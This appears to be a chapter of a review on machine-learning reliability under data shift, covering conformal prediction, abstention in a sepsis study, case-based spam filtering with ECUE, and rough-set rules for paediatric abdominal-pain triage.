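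Reweighting requires only the inputs of the new patients, not their outcomes. Each calibration patient gets the weight

weight = how common such patients are in the new hospital ÷ how common they were in the old one

If older patients are twice as common in the new hospital, each older calibration patient counts twice. The threshold becomes the score that has the chosen share of the total weight below it, with a small allowance for the new patient. This is valid under pure covariate shift with known weights, but it cannot correct for kinds of patients missing from the calibration data. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, coverage on pancreatic cancers from a different group of patients was 84.7 percent with or without reweighting, against a target of 95 percent.

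Other methods enlarge the sets. Adaptive conformal inference changes the threshold as outcomes arrive, making the sets larger after errors. In Lee's three worst tasks, it raised coverage by 48 to 72 points, but in one of them the sets then contained 74 to 89 percent of the 459 possible answers. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, used the model's own predictions in place of new outcomes, with an adjustment for uncertain predictions. On images, this reduced the loss of coverage but also made the sets larger.

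### Errors and unanswered cases

Abstention can keep errors down after a real shift, but often by leaving most cases unanswered. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a system for sorting skin lesions on images from different devices. Its accuracy on the cases it answered fell only from 97.9 to 93.0 percent, but the share it answered fell from 32 to 11.5 percent, leaving nearly nine in ten cases for people to handle.

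An abstention rule may also select the wrong cases to answer. *The dashboard says "perfect"* used network traffic records to detect attacks. A model trained on data from 2017 and tested on data from 2018 answered 16 percent of cases, and 97.9 percent of its answers were correct. Under the same rule, a model trained on 2018 and tested on 2017 answered 46 percent of cases, and only 42.3 percent of its answers were correct. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found a more gradual version of this problem, in which the cases that models answered were less and less likely to be the easy ones as shifts grew stronger.

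In the network study, the share of unanswered cases rose sharply in all twelve trials, so a jump in abstentions can be a warning that the data have changed. The kidney-disease model based on logistic regression would not have given this warning, because it never abstained. Whether abstentions rise depends partly on how the system decides when to abstain. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) compared two methods on unusual rows from 18 tables. The abstention rate rose by a median of 4.6 percentage points with a rule that abstained when the prediction interval was wide, and by 19.3 points with a component trained specifically to decide when to abstain.

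The results are better in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, where boosted trees misclassified 129 of 789 lymphoma samples from an outside dataset. The conformal version flagged 112 of those 129 as uncertain. Evaluating it also requires knowing how many correctly classified samples it flagged, since a system that flagged every sample would catch every error.

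### The blood-count study of sepsis

Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, reported that their sepsis models still performed well at other hospitals, and attributed this partly to "controllable" artificial intelligence. They trained the models on emergency patients in Palermo and tested them on five other groups of patients at Italian hospitals, some in emergency departments and some in intensive care. The AUROCs were 0.91 to 0.98 in Palermo and 0.75 to 0.95 elsewhere.

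The researchers used standard logistic regression, support vector machine, decision tree, random forest and boosted tree models. None used stored cases, rough sets or fuzzy sets. "Controllable" meant that the researchers added explanations of which measurements mattered and a rule that withheld predictions unless the model's confidence exceeded 0.75. A patient with a predicted sepsis risk between 0.25 and 0.75 therefore got no prediction. This resembles the three-way decisions used with rough sets, but it only applies two cut-offs to a learned model's output.

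The researchers also derived a short set of rules from the decision tree. The rules use the neutrophil count and the monocyte distribution width (MDW), which measures how much certain white blood cells vary in size. They classify a patient as having sepsis if the MDW is above 24.1, and abstain if the MDW is between 20.5 and 24.1 and the neutrophil count is above 8.6 billion per litre. They classify all other patients as free of sepsis.

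Abstention cannot explain the AUROCs in the new hospitals, because they were calculated from the models' scores for every patient. The MDW measurement probably contributed more. In Palermo, a single MDW cut-off, without any learned model, had 90 percent sensitivity and 89 percent specificity. The analyser at one hospital, in Milan, does not measure MDW, so the researchers estimated it from other blood values. The positive predictive value there was low, but having only six patients with sepsis out of 100 would lower it anyway.

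Abstention reduced errors for nearly all the models and hospitals. Each model still made predictions for more than half of the patients at every hospital, and usually for more than 70 percent. With boosted trees in Palermo, abstention raised the positive predictive value from 60 to 72 percent, and the model still made predictions for 97 percent of patients. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* introduced COMPOSER, an earlier sepsis model that can also abstain. Its positive predictive value on the same patients was 30 percent.

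The gains in sensitivity need careful interpretation because the study calculated them only for patients who got an answer. The short rules had a sensitivity of 81 percent over all patients and 94 percent over those who got an answer. The published percentages imply that the Palermo test included 21 patients with sepsis, of whom the rules identified 17, missed one and abstained on three. Excluding those three raises the sensitivity from 17 in 21 to 17 in 18 without identifying any more patients. A doctor who examines the three promptly may still detect their sepsis.

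The results are also less certain than they appear because so few patients had sepsis. The published margin of error for a sensitivity of 90 percent is 3 percentage points, which matches a calculation using all of the roughly 450 test patients. But sensitivity depends only on the 21 with sepsis, and for them the same formula gives about 13 points. The study found no significant decline in the new hospitals, but it could easily have missed a large decline because one group had 22 sepsis patients and another had six.

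## Case-based reasoning in a spam filter facing changing mail

A case-based system keeps its past examples and answers a new question by looking up the most similar ones, so adding a single example can change its next answer without retraining. A logistic regression or a set of boosted trees instead uses the examples to fit parameters, and its developers can then discard the examples. Being able to update without retraining makes case-based reasoning attractive where the relation between inputs and outcomes keeps changing. Spam is a good test because spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters.

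### From an old case to a new answer

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described the method as a cycle of four steps, which became the standard account:

1. Retrieve the stored case or cases most similar to the new problem.
2. Reuse their solution, either by copying it or by adapting it to fit the differences.
3. Revise the solution if a trial or an expert's check shows that it is wrong.
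4. Retain the problem and its solution as a case for the future.

A spam filter can copy a label from old emails to a new one, but other tasks require adapting the old solution. CHEF, an early meal-planning program, could answer a request for chicken and snow peas by retrieving a recipe for beef and broccoli, swapping the ingredients and adding a step for skinning the chicken. It could do this only because it contained knowledge about preparing chicken. Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, note that gathering such knowledge can take a lot of engineering work. They also question whether the most similar case is always the easiest to adapt.

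The third step usually happens outside the program. Aamodt and Plaza note that a medical treatment may take from a few hours to several months to show results. A system can store the case in the meantime, but should mark it as not yet evaluated.

In 1986 the shipbuilder General Dynamics began work on a rule-based program to help staff choose and fit valves for ships' pipes. Early tests went well, but the rules soon proved brittle and hard to maintain, so the company switched to a case-based system. It used the old rules to help fill the first case base and put the new system into use in 1990. According to Aamodt and Plaza, the system handled 20,000 problems in about its first ten months and cut costs by about 10 percent. That saving is relative to manual procedures, so it does not show that cases worked better than rules.

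### Finding the three nearest emails

To retrieve cases, a program needs a measure of similarity. A common one compares two cases feature by feature, gives each feature a similarity *s* between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average:

similarity = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₘ)

An expert can choose the weights *w*, or a program can learn them. Suppose a small spam filter records whether the sender is in the user's address book (weight 4) and whether the email contains each of the words "free" (3), "meeting" (2) and "invoice" (1). For each feature, *s* is 1 if two emails agree and 0 if they differ. A new email arrives from a sender who is not in the address book, and it contains "free" and "meeting" but not "invoice".

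| Stored email | Known sender | "free" | "meeting" | "invoice" | Similarity to the new email | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No | No | (4 + 3 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8 | Spam |
| B | No | Yes | No | Yes | (4 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.7 | Spam |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes | (4 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6 | Legitimate |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | No | (2 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.3 | Legitimate |

The three nearest emails are A, B and C. A majority vote would send the new email to the spam folder. A filter that requires all three to be spam would deliver it. This stricter rule protects legitimate mail but lets more spam through.

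### When nothing similar is on file

This procedure assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. Leake and Wilson (1999) distinguish this from a second assumption, that the case base will contain a case similar to each new problem. Either assumption can fail when a system's users, tasks or surroundings change. Concept drift undermines the first. For example, once spammers start to imitate the user's bank, emails that look like the bank's can no longer be assumed safe. The second assumption fails when a novel email resembles nothing in the case base.

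A failure of the second assumption is easy to miss because some stored case is always the nearest, however distant it is. In the clinic where every patient's marker is now 20 and no earlier patient's exceeded 10, the three nearest past patients might have values of 10, 9.8 and 9.7. If all three were ill, the vote would be unanimous for a new patient with a value of either 20 or 200.

The simplest safeguard is to retrieve only cases whose similarity to the new problem exceeds a threshold, so that the system can abstain when no case qualifies. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe both this method and retrieving a fixed number of the nearest cases as ordinary options. A system that retrieves the three nearest cases without a threshold never abstains for lack of similar cases. They also describe a stricter safeguard, in which each stored case comes with a set of tests, and the program rejects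 the case unless the tests give the same results on the new problem.

Shiu and Pal (2004), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, list "exceptions and novel cases" among the conditions that suit the method. But the same list requires that cases recur frequently and that relevant earlier cases be available, so "novel" here means a variation on a known problem. Shiu and Pal also say a case-based system can cope with incomplete data when the retrieved cases lie within a set measure of similarity.

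Even with a threshold, a program can detect novelty only in the features it records. Suppose the small filter receives its first email in Finnish. The email is from a stranger and contains none of the three English words, so it matches A on the sender, "meeting" and "invoice", for a similarity of 0.7. It also scores 0.7 against C. A threshold of 0.5 would not flag it, because the filter counts a word missing from both emails as a match.

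Features learned from huge datasets can mislead a search in a similar way. For example, the pathology models described earlier matched tissue images by hospital instead of by cancer.

### The ECUE filter

*A Case-based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering* (Delany, 2005) tested a filter called ECUE (Email Classification Using Examples). Each user's filter worked from that user's own mail. It described each email by 700 yes-or-no features, such as whether a particular word appeared. The features were chosen for how well they separated spam from legitimate mail in the training set. The filter then retrieved the three most similar stored emails and called the new one spam only if all three were spam.

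ECUE is a nearest-neighbour classifier with a carefully maintained store of examples. Aamodt and Plaza would not have considered it a typical case-based system, because they thought a typical case has a richer structure than a labelled list of values and a typical system can adapt old solutions. ECUE's results are therefore evidence about retrieval and updating, but not about adaptation.

A case base needs maintenance because it can get worse as it grows. Searches take longer, and new cases increasingly duplicate old ones. A mislabelled email also does harm every time the program retrieves it. Deleting cases is risky too, because they are often the system's main source of knowledge. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues warn that deleting one can leave the system permanently unable to solve some problems.

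ECUE's designers therefore removed redundant cases, along with noisy cases that caused other cases to be misclassified. The more common technique for noise deletes any case that its own neighbours would misclassify. The difference could matter for new kinds of mail, because the first example of a new type of spam may sit among legitimate emails that resemble it. The common technique would then delete that example as a mistake, while ECUE would keep it unless it led to errors on other emails.

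### A year of changing mail

The main test followed two mailboxes, one for 10 months and the other for 12. The first 1,000 emails in each were the training data, and the filter classified the remaining 9,000 or so in the order they arrived. The measure was average error, which is the mean of the share of legitimate mail marked as spam and the share of spam let through. Each day, the emails that the filter had misclassified were added to the case base with their correct labels.

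The case-based filter was compared with naive Bayes, then a standard method for filtering spam. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the evidence from all the words as if they occurred independently.

| Average error, percent | First mailbox (10 months) | Second mailbox (12 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, never updated | 7.6 | 13.6 |
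| Naive Bayes, errors added daily | 9.9 | 21.6 |
| ECUE, never updated | 9.6 | 27.0 |
| ECUE, errors added daily | 5.5 | 13.3 |
| ECUE, errors added daily and features reselected every three months | 5.1 | 6.5 |

ECUE needed updates to handle drift; storing cases was not enough. Without updates, it did worse than naive Bayes on both mailboxes, with about twice the error on the second. It outperformed naive Bayes only with updating, which roughly halved ECUE's error but made naive Bayes worse.

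This is probably because errors are not a representative sample of a person's mail. Suppose naive Bayes has learned from 500 legitimate emails, 25 of which contain the word "free". The user then corrects 30 legitimate emails that the filter marked as spam, and 25 of these contain "free". The estimated share of legitimate mail containing the word rises from 5 percent to 9.4 percent (50 of 530). "Free" now counts less as a sign of spam in every future email, although the user's mail has not changed. In a case base, the same 30 emails affect only new emails that resemble them.

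This also makes the comparison somewhat unfair to naive Bayes. A version trained on all the new mail, including the emails it had classified correctly, would have had a more representative sample and been a stronger baseline.

On the second mailbox, a year of daily corrections reduced ECUE's error only to 13.3 percent, almost the same as the 13.6 percent for a naive Bayes filter that nobody had updated. Choosing new features then halved ECUE's error. Adding cases could not do this because the program still described each new email by the original 700 features. If spammers began advertising a product whose name was not among those features, the name would not affect the similarity scores. On the first mailbox, new features lowered the error by only 0.4 percentage points, perhaps because the vocabulary there had changed less.

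Another study of the same filter supports the view that its strength lay in updating. In *An Assessment of Case-Based Reasoning for Spam Filtering*, Delaney, Cunningham and Coyle (2005) found that ECUE and naive Bayes performed about equally well in repeated tests on held-out parts of a dataset, but that ECUE had some advantage when the filters had to follow drift over time.

Two mailboxes are a small sample, however many emails they contain, because each gives only one history of drift. The two were also very different. Without updates, ECUE's error was almost three times as high on the second mailbox as on the first. Naive Bayes might have done better than ECUE on a third. The experiment also used the spam and rival filters of its time, so the error rates are weak evidence of how ECUE would compare with current filters.

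### Maintaining one case base or several

A filter can also follow drift by keeping an ensemble of classifiers from different periods, adding new members and dropping old ones. *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift* (Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal, 2006) tested this on two mailboxes, each with 10,000 emails spanning a year. Every ensemble contained up to ten nearest-neighbour classifiers, each built from a separate block of mail with its own features. Under majority voting, the most accurate type of ensemble also discarded members that had performed worse than average on recent mail. ECUE was updated daily with the emails it had misclassified and monthly with new features.

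The researchers tried both a majority vote and a stricter rule. The stricter rule required all three neighbours to be spam for ECUE, and a spam score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for the ensemble.

| | First mailbox: average error | First mailbox: legitimate mail called spam | Second mailbox: average error | Second mailbox: legitimate mail called spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECUE, majority vote | 5.6 percent | 8.0 percent | 6.1 percent | 7.2 percent |
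| Pruned ensemble, majority vote | 7.0 percent | 12.7 percent | 7.5 percent | 6.7 percent |
| ECUE, strict rule | 4.7 percent | 2.2 percent | 7.2 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Pruned ensemble, strict rule | 10.0 percent | 1.2 percent | 19.2 percent | 0.6 percent |

With majority voting, the differences between ECUE and the pruned ensemble were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the study (Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal, 2005) called ECUE's approach "more effective" than the ensembles, but the 2006 paper calls it "at least as effective", which fits the results better.

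Under the strict rule, the differences were significant but did not all favour the same system. On the second mailbox, the pruned ensemble misclassified only 0.6 percent of legitimate mail as spam, against ECUE's 2.3 percent. But the average errors imply that the ensemble let through about 38 percent of the spam, while ECUE let through about 12 percent. Someone who cannot risk losing a client's email might still prefer the ensemble.

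A fairer test would set both systems to lose the same share of legitimate mail. The results include one such comparison, on the first mailbox. An ensemble built from overlapping blocks of mail lost 2.2 percent of legitimate mail under the strict rule, the same share as ECUE. Its average error was 7.6 percent, compared with ECUE's 4.7 percent.

Better handling of drift may not explain ECUE's lead. Delany and colleagues also tested the methods on four smaller datasets with the emails in random order, which removes drift. ECUE's error there was 4.4 percent and the best ensemble's was 6.2 percent, a gap of 1.8 percentage points. On the two changing mailboxes, with the same majority vote, the gap was smaller, at 1.4 points. ECUE may therefore have been the better classifier from the start. Ensembles tend to help when their members make different mistakes, and the researchers cite an earlier finding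 that nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on different samples are not diverse enough for this.

The comparison also included only nearest-neighbour classifiers, even as members of the ensemble. It therefore compared ways of maintaining stored examples and did not test whether storing examples is better than fitting a model.

The results for a sliding window show that discarding too many old examples can make a filter less accurate. Each month, this method replaced its whole training set with 1,000 emails from a more recent period. Its average error rates were 13.4 and 13.9 percent, more than twice ECUE's under majority voting. Part of the gap may come from the update schedule, because ECUE learned from its errors every day and the window moved only once a month. But the window also lost examples of older kinds of mail that were still arriving.

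### A distance that needs no word list

Reselecting features means rebuilding the case base, and between rebuilds the filter cannot use new words. In 2007, Delany and Derek Bridge tested a distance based on file compression, which has no list of features to keep up to date. If *C*(*x*) is the size of email *x* after compression and *C*(*xy*) is the size of two emails compressed together, one such distance is

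distance = *C*(*xy*) ÷ (*C*(*x*) + *C*(*y*))

A compression program saves space by storing repeated text only once. Suppose two emails each compress to 2,000 bytes. If they share many phrases, they might take only 2,400 bytes when compressed together. The distance between them is this combined size divided by the 4,000 bytes they take separately, or 0.6. If they share almost nothing, they will take nearly 4,000 bytes together, and the distance will be close to 1.

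Delany and Bridge found lower error rates with compression than with word features when the mail drifted. A new product name affects the distance as soon as one email containing it is in the case base. The Finnish email that looked familiar to the small filter would also be far from every English one, apart from any shared formatting, so a threshold would be more likely to catch it. But compression is slow, because the program has to run it for every stored email it compares with the new one.

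### Corrections that somebody has to supply

The updated versions of ECUE depended on the user finding and reporting errors. With majority voting on the second mailbox, the filter misclassified 5.0 percent of spam and 7.2 percent of legitimate mail. At those rates, the user would have to correct between 450 and 650 of about 9,000 emails in a year.

Missed spam is easy to find because it appears in the inbox. To find legitimate email the filter removed, the user has to search the spam folder, a chore the filter is supposed to prevent. A user who corrected only the errors in the inbox would add only spam to the case base, making the filter more likely to remove legitimate mail.

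In *Generating Estimates of Classification Confidence for a Case-Based Spam Filter*, Delany, Cunningham and colleagues (2005) tried to reduce this work by identifying spam verdicts that were safe to leave unchecked. They calculated five measures of confidence from an email's neighbours and tested them on five datasets from two people's mail. For each measure, they looked for the threshold that marked the most spam verdicts as confident without including any legitimate email.

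No single measure was reliable. The best covered 54.8 percent of spam verdicts on average, but only 21 percent on one dataset. The researchers call the figures for individual measures very optimistic, because they chose the thresholds using the same emails they were scoring. The best settings for a single measure also varied widely, with thresholds from 58 to 991, so a setting that suits one mailbox may fail on another. Combining the measures raised the average to 79.1 percent and the lowest figure to 55.4 percent. The researchers also report that a simple vote among the measures was very effective on unseen mail.

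Confidence measures of this kind can also fail to detect novel emails. One of them divides an email's similarity to the nearest spam by its similarity to the nearest legitimate mail. Similarities of 0.90 and 0.45 give a ratio of 2, and so do similarities of 0.10 and 0.05, although an email with the second pair resembles nothing in the case base. The ratio helps with emails near the boundary between spam and legitimate mail, but a system also has to check the similarities themselves to find emails unlike any it has stored.

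Outside email, the correct answer often arrives too late for daily updating. A user can recognize spam at a glance, whereas a hospital may wait days for a confirmed sepsis diagnosis. Until that confirmation arrives, a case-based sepsis alarm that learns from its errors could repeat the same mistake on every similar patient.

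## Rough sets in the triage of children with abdominal pain

When an email's three nearest neighbours disagree, a filter such as ECUE can take a vote without showing the user that the evidence was split. Rough-set methods preserve the disagreement by separating past cases whose recorded attributes determine the outcome from those that look alike but ended differently. A Canadian and European team used this approach to advise emergency staff on children with abdominal pain. In most of these children the pain goes away by itself, but some have appendicitis, and the two groups can look alike on arrival.

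### Certain cases and doubtful ones

Rough-set analysis starts with an information table, which has a row for each case, a column for each attribute and a column for the outcome. The five patients below are invented. "Guarding" means that the abdominal muscles tense when a doctor presses on the abdomen.

| Patient | Guarding | Fever | Appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
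| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | No |

Let *I*(*x*) be the group of patients who are indiscernible from patient *x* (they match on guarding and fever), including *x*. This table has three such groups: patients 1 and 2, patients 3 and 4, and patient 5 alone. For any set of patients *X*, such as those with appendicitis, the definitions are:

lower approximation of *X* = every *x* for which all of *I*(*x*) lies in *X*

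upper approximation of *X* = every *x* for which at least one member of *I*(*x*) lies in *X*

boundary region of *X* = upper approximation − lower approximation

The lower approximation of appendicitis contains patients 1 and 2, who certainly belong. The upper approximation contains patients 1 to 4, so patients 3 and 4 form the boundary region. No rule that uses only guarding and fever can classify both correctly. Patient 5 certainly does not have appendicitis.

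The quality of classification is the share of patients whom the attributes place with certainty:

quality = (patients in the lower approximation of any outcome) ÷ (all patients) = 3/5

This number measures how consistent the table is, not how well it predicts. If patient 3 had a high white blood cell count and patient 4 a normal one, adding a column for the count would raise the quality to 1. Adding a column for chart numbers would do the same, because no two patients would match any more, even though chart numbers do not help with diagnosis.

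A reduct is a set of attributes that gives the same quality as the full set and contains no unnecessary attributes. Fever alone classifies only patients 1 and 2 with certainty, so its quality is 2/5. Guarding alone classifies only patient 5 with certainty, so its quality is 1/5. The only reduct here therefore contains both attributes. Vagin and Yeremeyev, in *Modelling Human Reasoning in Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2007), note that finding the shortest reduct is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large table. Programs usually compute an approximation instead.

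In a large table, one unusual patient can push a whole group into the boundary. The variable-precision version of rough sets therefore admits a group to the lower approximation if a large enough share of it has the same outcome:

(members of *I*(*x*) that lie in *X*) ÷ (all members of *I*(*x*)) ≥ β

With β = 1, this is the original definition. With β = 0.8, a group of ten matching children counts as certain appendicitis if at least eight of them had it. Patients 3 and 4 stay in the boundary because only half of their group had appendicitis.

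### A child who matches nobody

If a child arrives with a fever but no guarding, no recorded patient matches, so the approximations give no answer, but rules derived from the table do. A program derives these rules by looking for short conditions that fit only patients with one outcome. From patient 5 it can derive "if there is no guarding, there is no appendicitis", and from patients 1 and 2 "if there is a fever, there is appendicitis".

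Both rules apply to the new child, and they conflict. A program that resolves conflicts by counting supporting patients would suggest appendicitis by two to one. If the second rule had kept the longer condition "guarding and fever", only the first rule would apply, and the program would give the opposite advice.

Reporting the clash would at least warn the doctor, but an unfamiliar case may not cause one. Rough sets reveal conflicts among past cases, and there are no past cases of a new kind of problem. For example, a child with neither sign may have swallowed several magnets, which can damage the bowel. The table has no column for magnets, so the child matches patient 5 exactly and gets the advice "no appendicitis". That advice is probably correct, but it is dangerous if staff take it as a reason to send the child home.

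### The Ottawa charts

In *Supporting triage of children with abdominal pain in the emergency room*, Wilk, Słowiński and colleagues (2005) derived rules from the charts of 647 patients seen at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, in Ottawa, between 1997 and 2000. The outcome was the triage decision on the chart. Staff had recorded 394 children (61 percent) as "resolution", meaning the pain subsided and the child could go home. They had referred 195 (30 percent) to a surgeon for suspected appendicitis and classed the other 58 (9 percent) as "not yet diagnosed", which meant further evaluation in hospital.

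Medical texts recommended the 12 attributes, which included the site and duration of the pain, vomiting, temperature, guarding and the white blood cell count. The researchers sorted numerical values into bands, which for temperature were below 37 °C, 37 to 39 °C, and above 39 °C. Rough sets keep the sharp boundaries between such bands, which fuzzy sets are meant to soften.

Even with such broad bands, the attributes allow 31,104 combinations. If every chart were complete and no two children had the same values, the 647 charts would cover about 2 percent of them. Most combinations, like that of the child with a fever and no guarding, therefore match no recorded patient exactly, and advice about such children depends on how well the short rules generalize.

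### Blanks in the charts

Many charts were incomplete. The white cell count was missing from 29 percent, guarding from 26 percent and rebound tenderness (pain when the doctor releases the pressure) from 34 percent. The gaps were not random, since the count was missing for 44 percent of the children whose pain resolved but for under 3 percent of those referred to a surgeon. Staff often saw no need for a blood test when a child seemed well.

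One common way to handle blanks is to treat "not recorded" as a value of its own. The danger is that a missing entry can then support a rule. Suppose a sixth chart joins the five invented patients, for a child with no fever, a blank for guarding, and appendicitis. This child matches nobody and becomes a certain case, which supports the rule "if nobody recorded guarding and there is no fever, there is appendicitis", and the quality rises from 3/5 to 4/6.

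Wilk and colleagues instead let a missing value match any value. The sixth child then matches patients 3, 4 and 5, since the missing entry could be either yes or no. Patient 5 now shares a group with a child who had appendicitis, which moves patient 5 into the boundary and leaves only patients 1 and 2 as certain. The quality drops to 2/6, which better reflects the missing data. Matching is also no longer transitive, because patient 3 matches the sixth child and the sixth child matches patient 5, but patients 3 and 5 do not match each other. The approximations still work because the program calculates a separate group for each patient.

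How blanks were treated made a large difference to the results on the Ottawa data. With all 12 attributes, the quality was 0.64 when a blank could match any value and 0.915 when it counted as a value of its own. About a quarter of the charts therefore seemed possible to classify with certainty only because of which entries staff had left blank.

The researchers also ranked the attributes by their Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average amount by which an attribute raises the quality when added to each possible combination of the others. In the table of five patients, guarding raises the quality by 0.2 whether it is added first or after fever, so its Shapley value is 0.2. Fever raises it by 0.4 either way, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The two values sum to 0.6, the quality with both attributes.

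When missing entries were treated as a value, the white cell count came first in the Ottawa ranking, although nearly 30 percent of its entries were missing. Wilk and colleagues thought this very questionable and warned that it would probably produce rules that assign a triage decision whenever the count is missing. Such a rule might recommend sending a child home because the doctor had not yet ordered the test. It would resemble the sepsis alarm that responded to doctors' own orders, and would fail at any hospital with different testing habits.

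When missing values were treated as matching any value, the white cell count fell to second from last in the ranking. This method is safer, but it makes attributes seem unimportant when staff seldom record them. Guarding, the white cell count and rebound tenderness took the last three places and also had the most missing values. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how useful they would be if doctors always checked them.

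### How accurate the rules were

The only reduct contained all 12 attributes, so none could be dropped without weakening the classification. The researchers began with the top five in the Shapley ranking (temperature, duration of pain, sex, vomiting and site of pain) and added the rest one at a time. They derived rules with two programs, LEM2 and Explore. LEM2 finds a minimal set of rules that covers the certain cases, while Explore finds every rule that meets a chosen standard of strength. Both required a rule to be right about at least 80 percent of the children it fitted.

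To test the rules, they split the charts into ten parts, derived rules from nine and applied them to the tenth, repeating this until each part had been tested. They ran the whole procedure five times and averaged the results.

| Attributes and program | All children | Resolution | Surgical referral | Not yet diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Explore | 63.5 percent | 66.6 percent | 71.5 percent | 10.7 percent |
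| 8, Explore | 72.8 percent | 78.8 percent | 80.4 percent | 6.1 percent |
| 11, Explore | 76.0 percent | 83.1 percent | 83.3 percent | 3.1 percent |
| 12, Explore | 76.9 percent | 84.6 percent | 84.0 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 12, LEM2 | 75.1 percent | 85.7 percent | 74.1 percent | 7.0 percent |

A program that always answered "resolution" would be right 61 percent of the time but would never recommend calling a surgeon. The reported figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team ranked the attributes using all the charts and tuned Explore with the same kind of test. They also measure agreement with the triage decisions on the charts, so they should not be compared with the 50 to 60 percent accuracy that the paper gives for triage nurses in diagnosing appendicitis.

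The rules failed almost completely on the children whom doctors had found hardest to classify. With Explore and all 12 attributes, they correctly identified on average fewer than one of the 58 children who were not yet diagnosed. They assigned most of the others to "resolution", an error that could send a sick child home. As Explore received more attributes, its overall accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, while its accuracy on this group fell by 10 points.

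Wilk and colleagues suggested that the charts might lack something doctors use to tell these children from healthy ones, or that the two groups might be impossible to tell apart at that stage, so doctors keep all doubtful children in for observation. In the second case, the category "not yet diagnosed" is the doctors' own boundary region.

Rough sets can express such doubt directly, with a rule that ends in "resolution or not yet diagnosed", but the 80 percent standard removed much of that doubt from the rules. Of the children in these two classes, 87 percent belonged to "resolution", so even a group in which the attributes did not separate the two would meet the standard and produce the plain advice "resolution". The researchers had relaxed the definition to get stronger rules, but they gave up part of what distinguishes rough sets from an ordinary classifier.

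They did not compare the rules with other kinds of model. Vagin and Yeremeyev compared their own rough-set method with C4.5, then a standard program for building decision trees, on 11 public datasets. The rough-set method averaged 88.9 percent accuracy, against 83.2 percent for C4.5. Two of the datasets, both artificial logic puzzles, account for about 60 percent of that gap. The datasets were familiar ones, so the results do not show how rough sets compare after a shift or with today's models.

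### Reading the six rules

One advantage of rules is that anyone can inspect them. In *Rough set theory based prognostic classification models for hospice referral*, Gil-Herrera, Aden-Buie and colleagues argue that to be clinically credible, a model should be accurate, its data should be simple to collect, and a doctor should be able to trace its result. The five-attribute version of the Ottawa system, meant for use shortly after arrival, had only six rules. The last column gives the number of children with that outcome whom each rule fitted.

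| Advice | Conditions | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Pain outside the lower abdomen | 215 |
| Resolution | Temperature below 37 °C, no vomiting | 152 |
| Surgical referral | Boy, pain at the lower right for 1 to 7 days, vomiting | 56 |
| Surgical referral | Boy, pain at the lower right, temperature below 37 °C, vomiting | 33 |
| Not yet diagnosed | Pain for up to 24 hours, temperature above 39 °C | 1 |
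| Not yet diagnosed | Boy, pain outside the lower abdomen, temperature above 39 °C, no vomiting | 2 |

The two rules for keeping a child in hospital are based on three children at most. Any boy who fits the last rule also fits the first, which is supported by more than a hundred times as many children. If the program gave more weight to better-supported rules, it would have sent such boys home, which may partly explain the poor results.

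Both rules for calling a surgeon apply only to boys. A girl with three days of lower-right abdominal pain, vomiting and a temperature of 38 °C fits none of the six rules. In the eight-attribute version, 11 of the 12 surgical rules require a boy. Appendicitis is somewhat more common in boys, but girls get it too. A surgeon reading the list can spot this pattern in a minute, but finding it in a neural network would take a deliberate test.

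The two surgical rules together fitted at most 46 percent of the children referred to a surgeon, yet in the tests, five-attribute rules correctly classified 71 percent of them. The program must therefore have often answered when no rule fitted fully, probably by choosing the closest one. This raises accuracy on familiar cases, but the system could have reported that no rule fitted, which is the closest thing this method has to a signal of novelty.

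### In the emergency department

The team built the rough-set model into a handheld system called Mobile Emergency Triage (MET). According to *Past Research*, the developers' own account, a doctor could ask for a recommendation at any time, however little information the system had. MET showed all three options with a strength score for each, which can reveal doubt that a single answer would hide. If a child's top two options scored 50 and 45, for example, the doctor could see that the choice was close.

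The hospital trial began with the system's advice hidden from doctors. While the trial was still running, ITBusiness.ca's *Can Palm Pilots influence the decisions of emergency doctors?* reported that it had 525 of an expected 600 participants. Ken Farion, an emergency physician at the hospital, entered 13 variables for each child, and the system scored the options. This version was built from data on roughly 700 past patients, so its rules probably differed from those derived from the 647 charts. Hiding the advice kept the comparison with doctors fair, but it prevented this stage from showing whether doctors would decide better with the system's help. The team planned to study that later by revealing the advice.

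In *Rough Set Methodology in Clinical Practice*, Farion, Michalowski and colleagues (2004) reported preliminary results comparing the system with physicians and residents (doctors still in training), and called them very encouraging. In *Prospective evaluation of the MET-AP system providing triage plans*, Farion, Michalowski and colleagues (2008) found that the system's overall accuracy was similar to that of experienced paediatric emergency physicians and that it worked without complete patient information. But its accuracy and safety needed more research.

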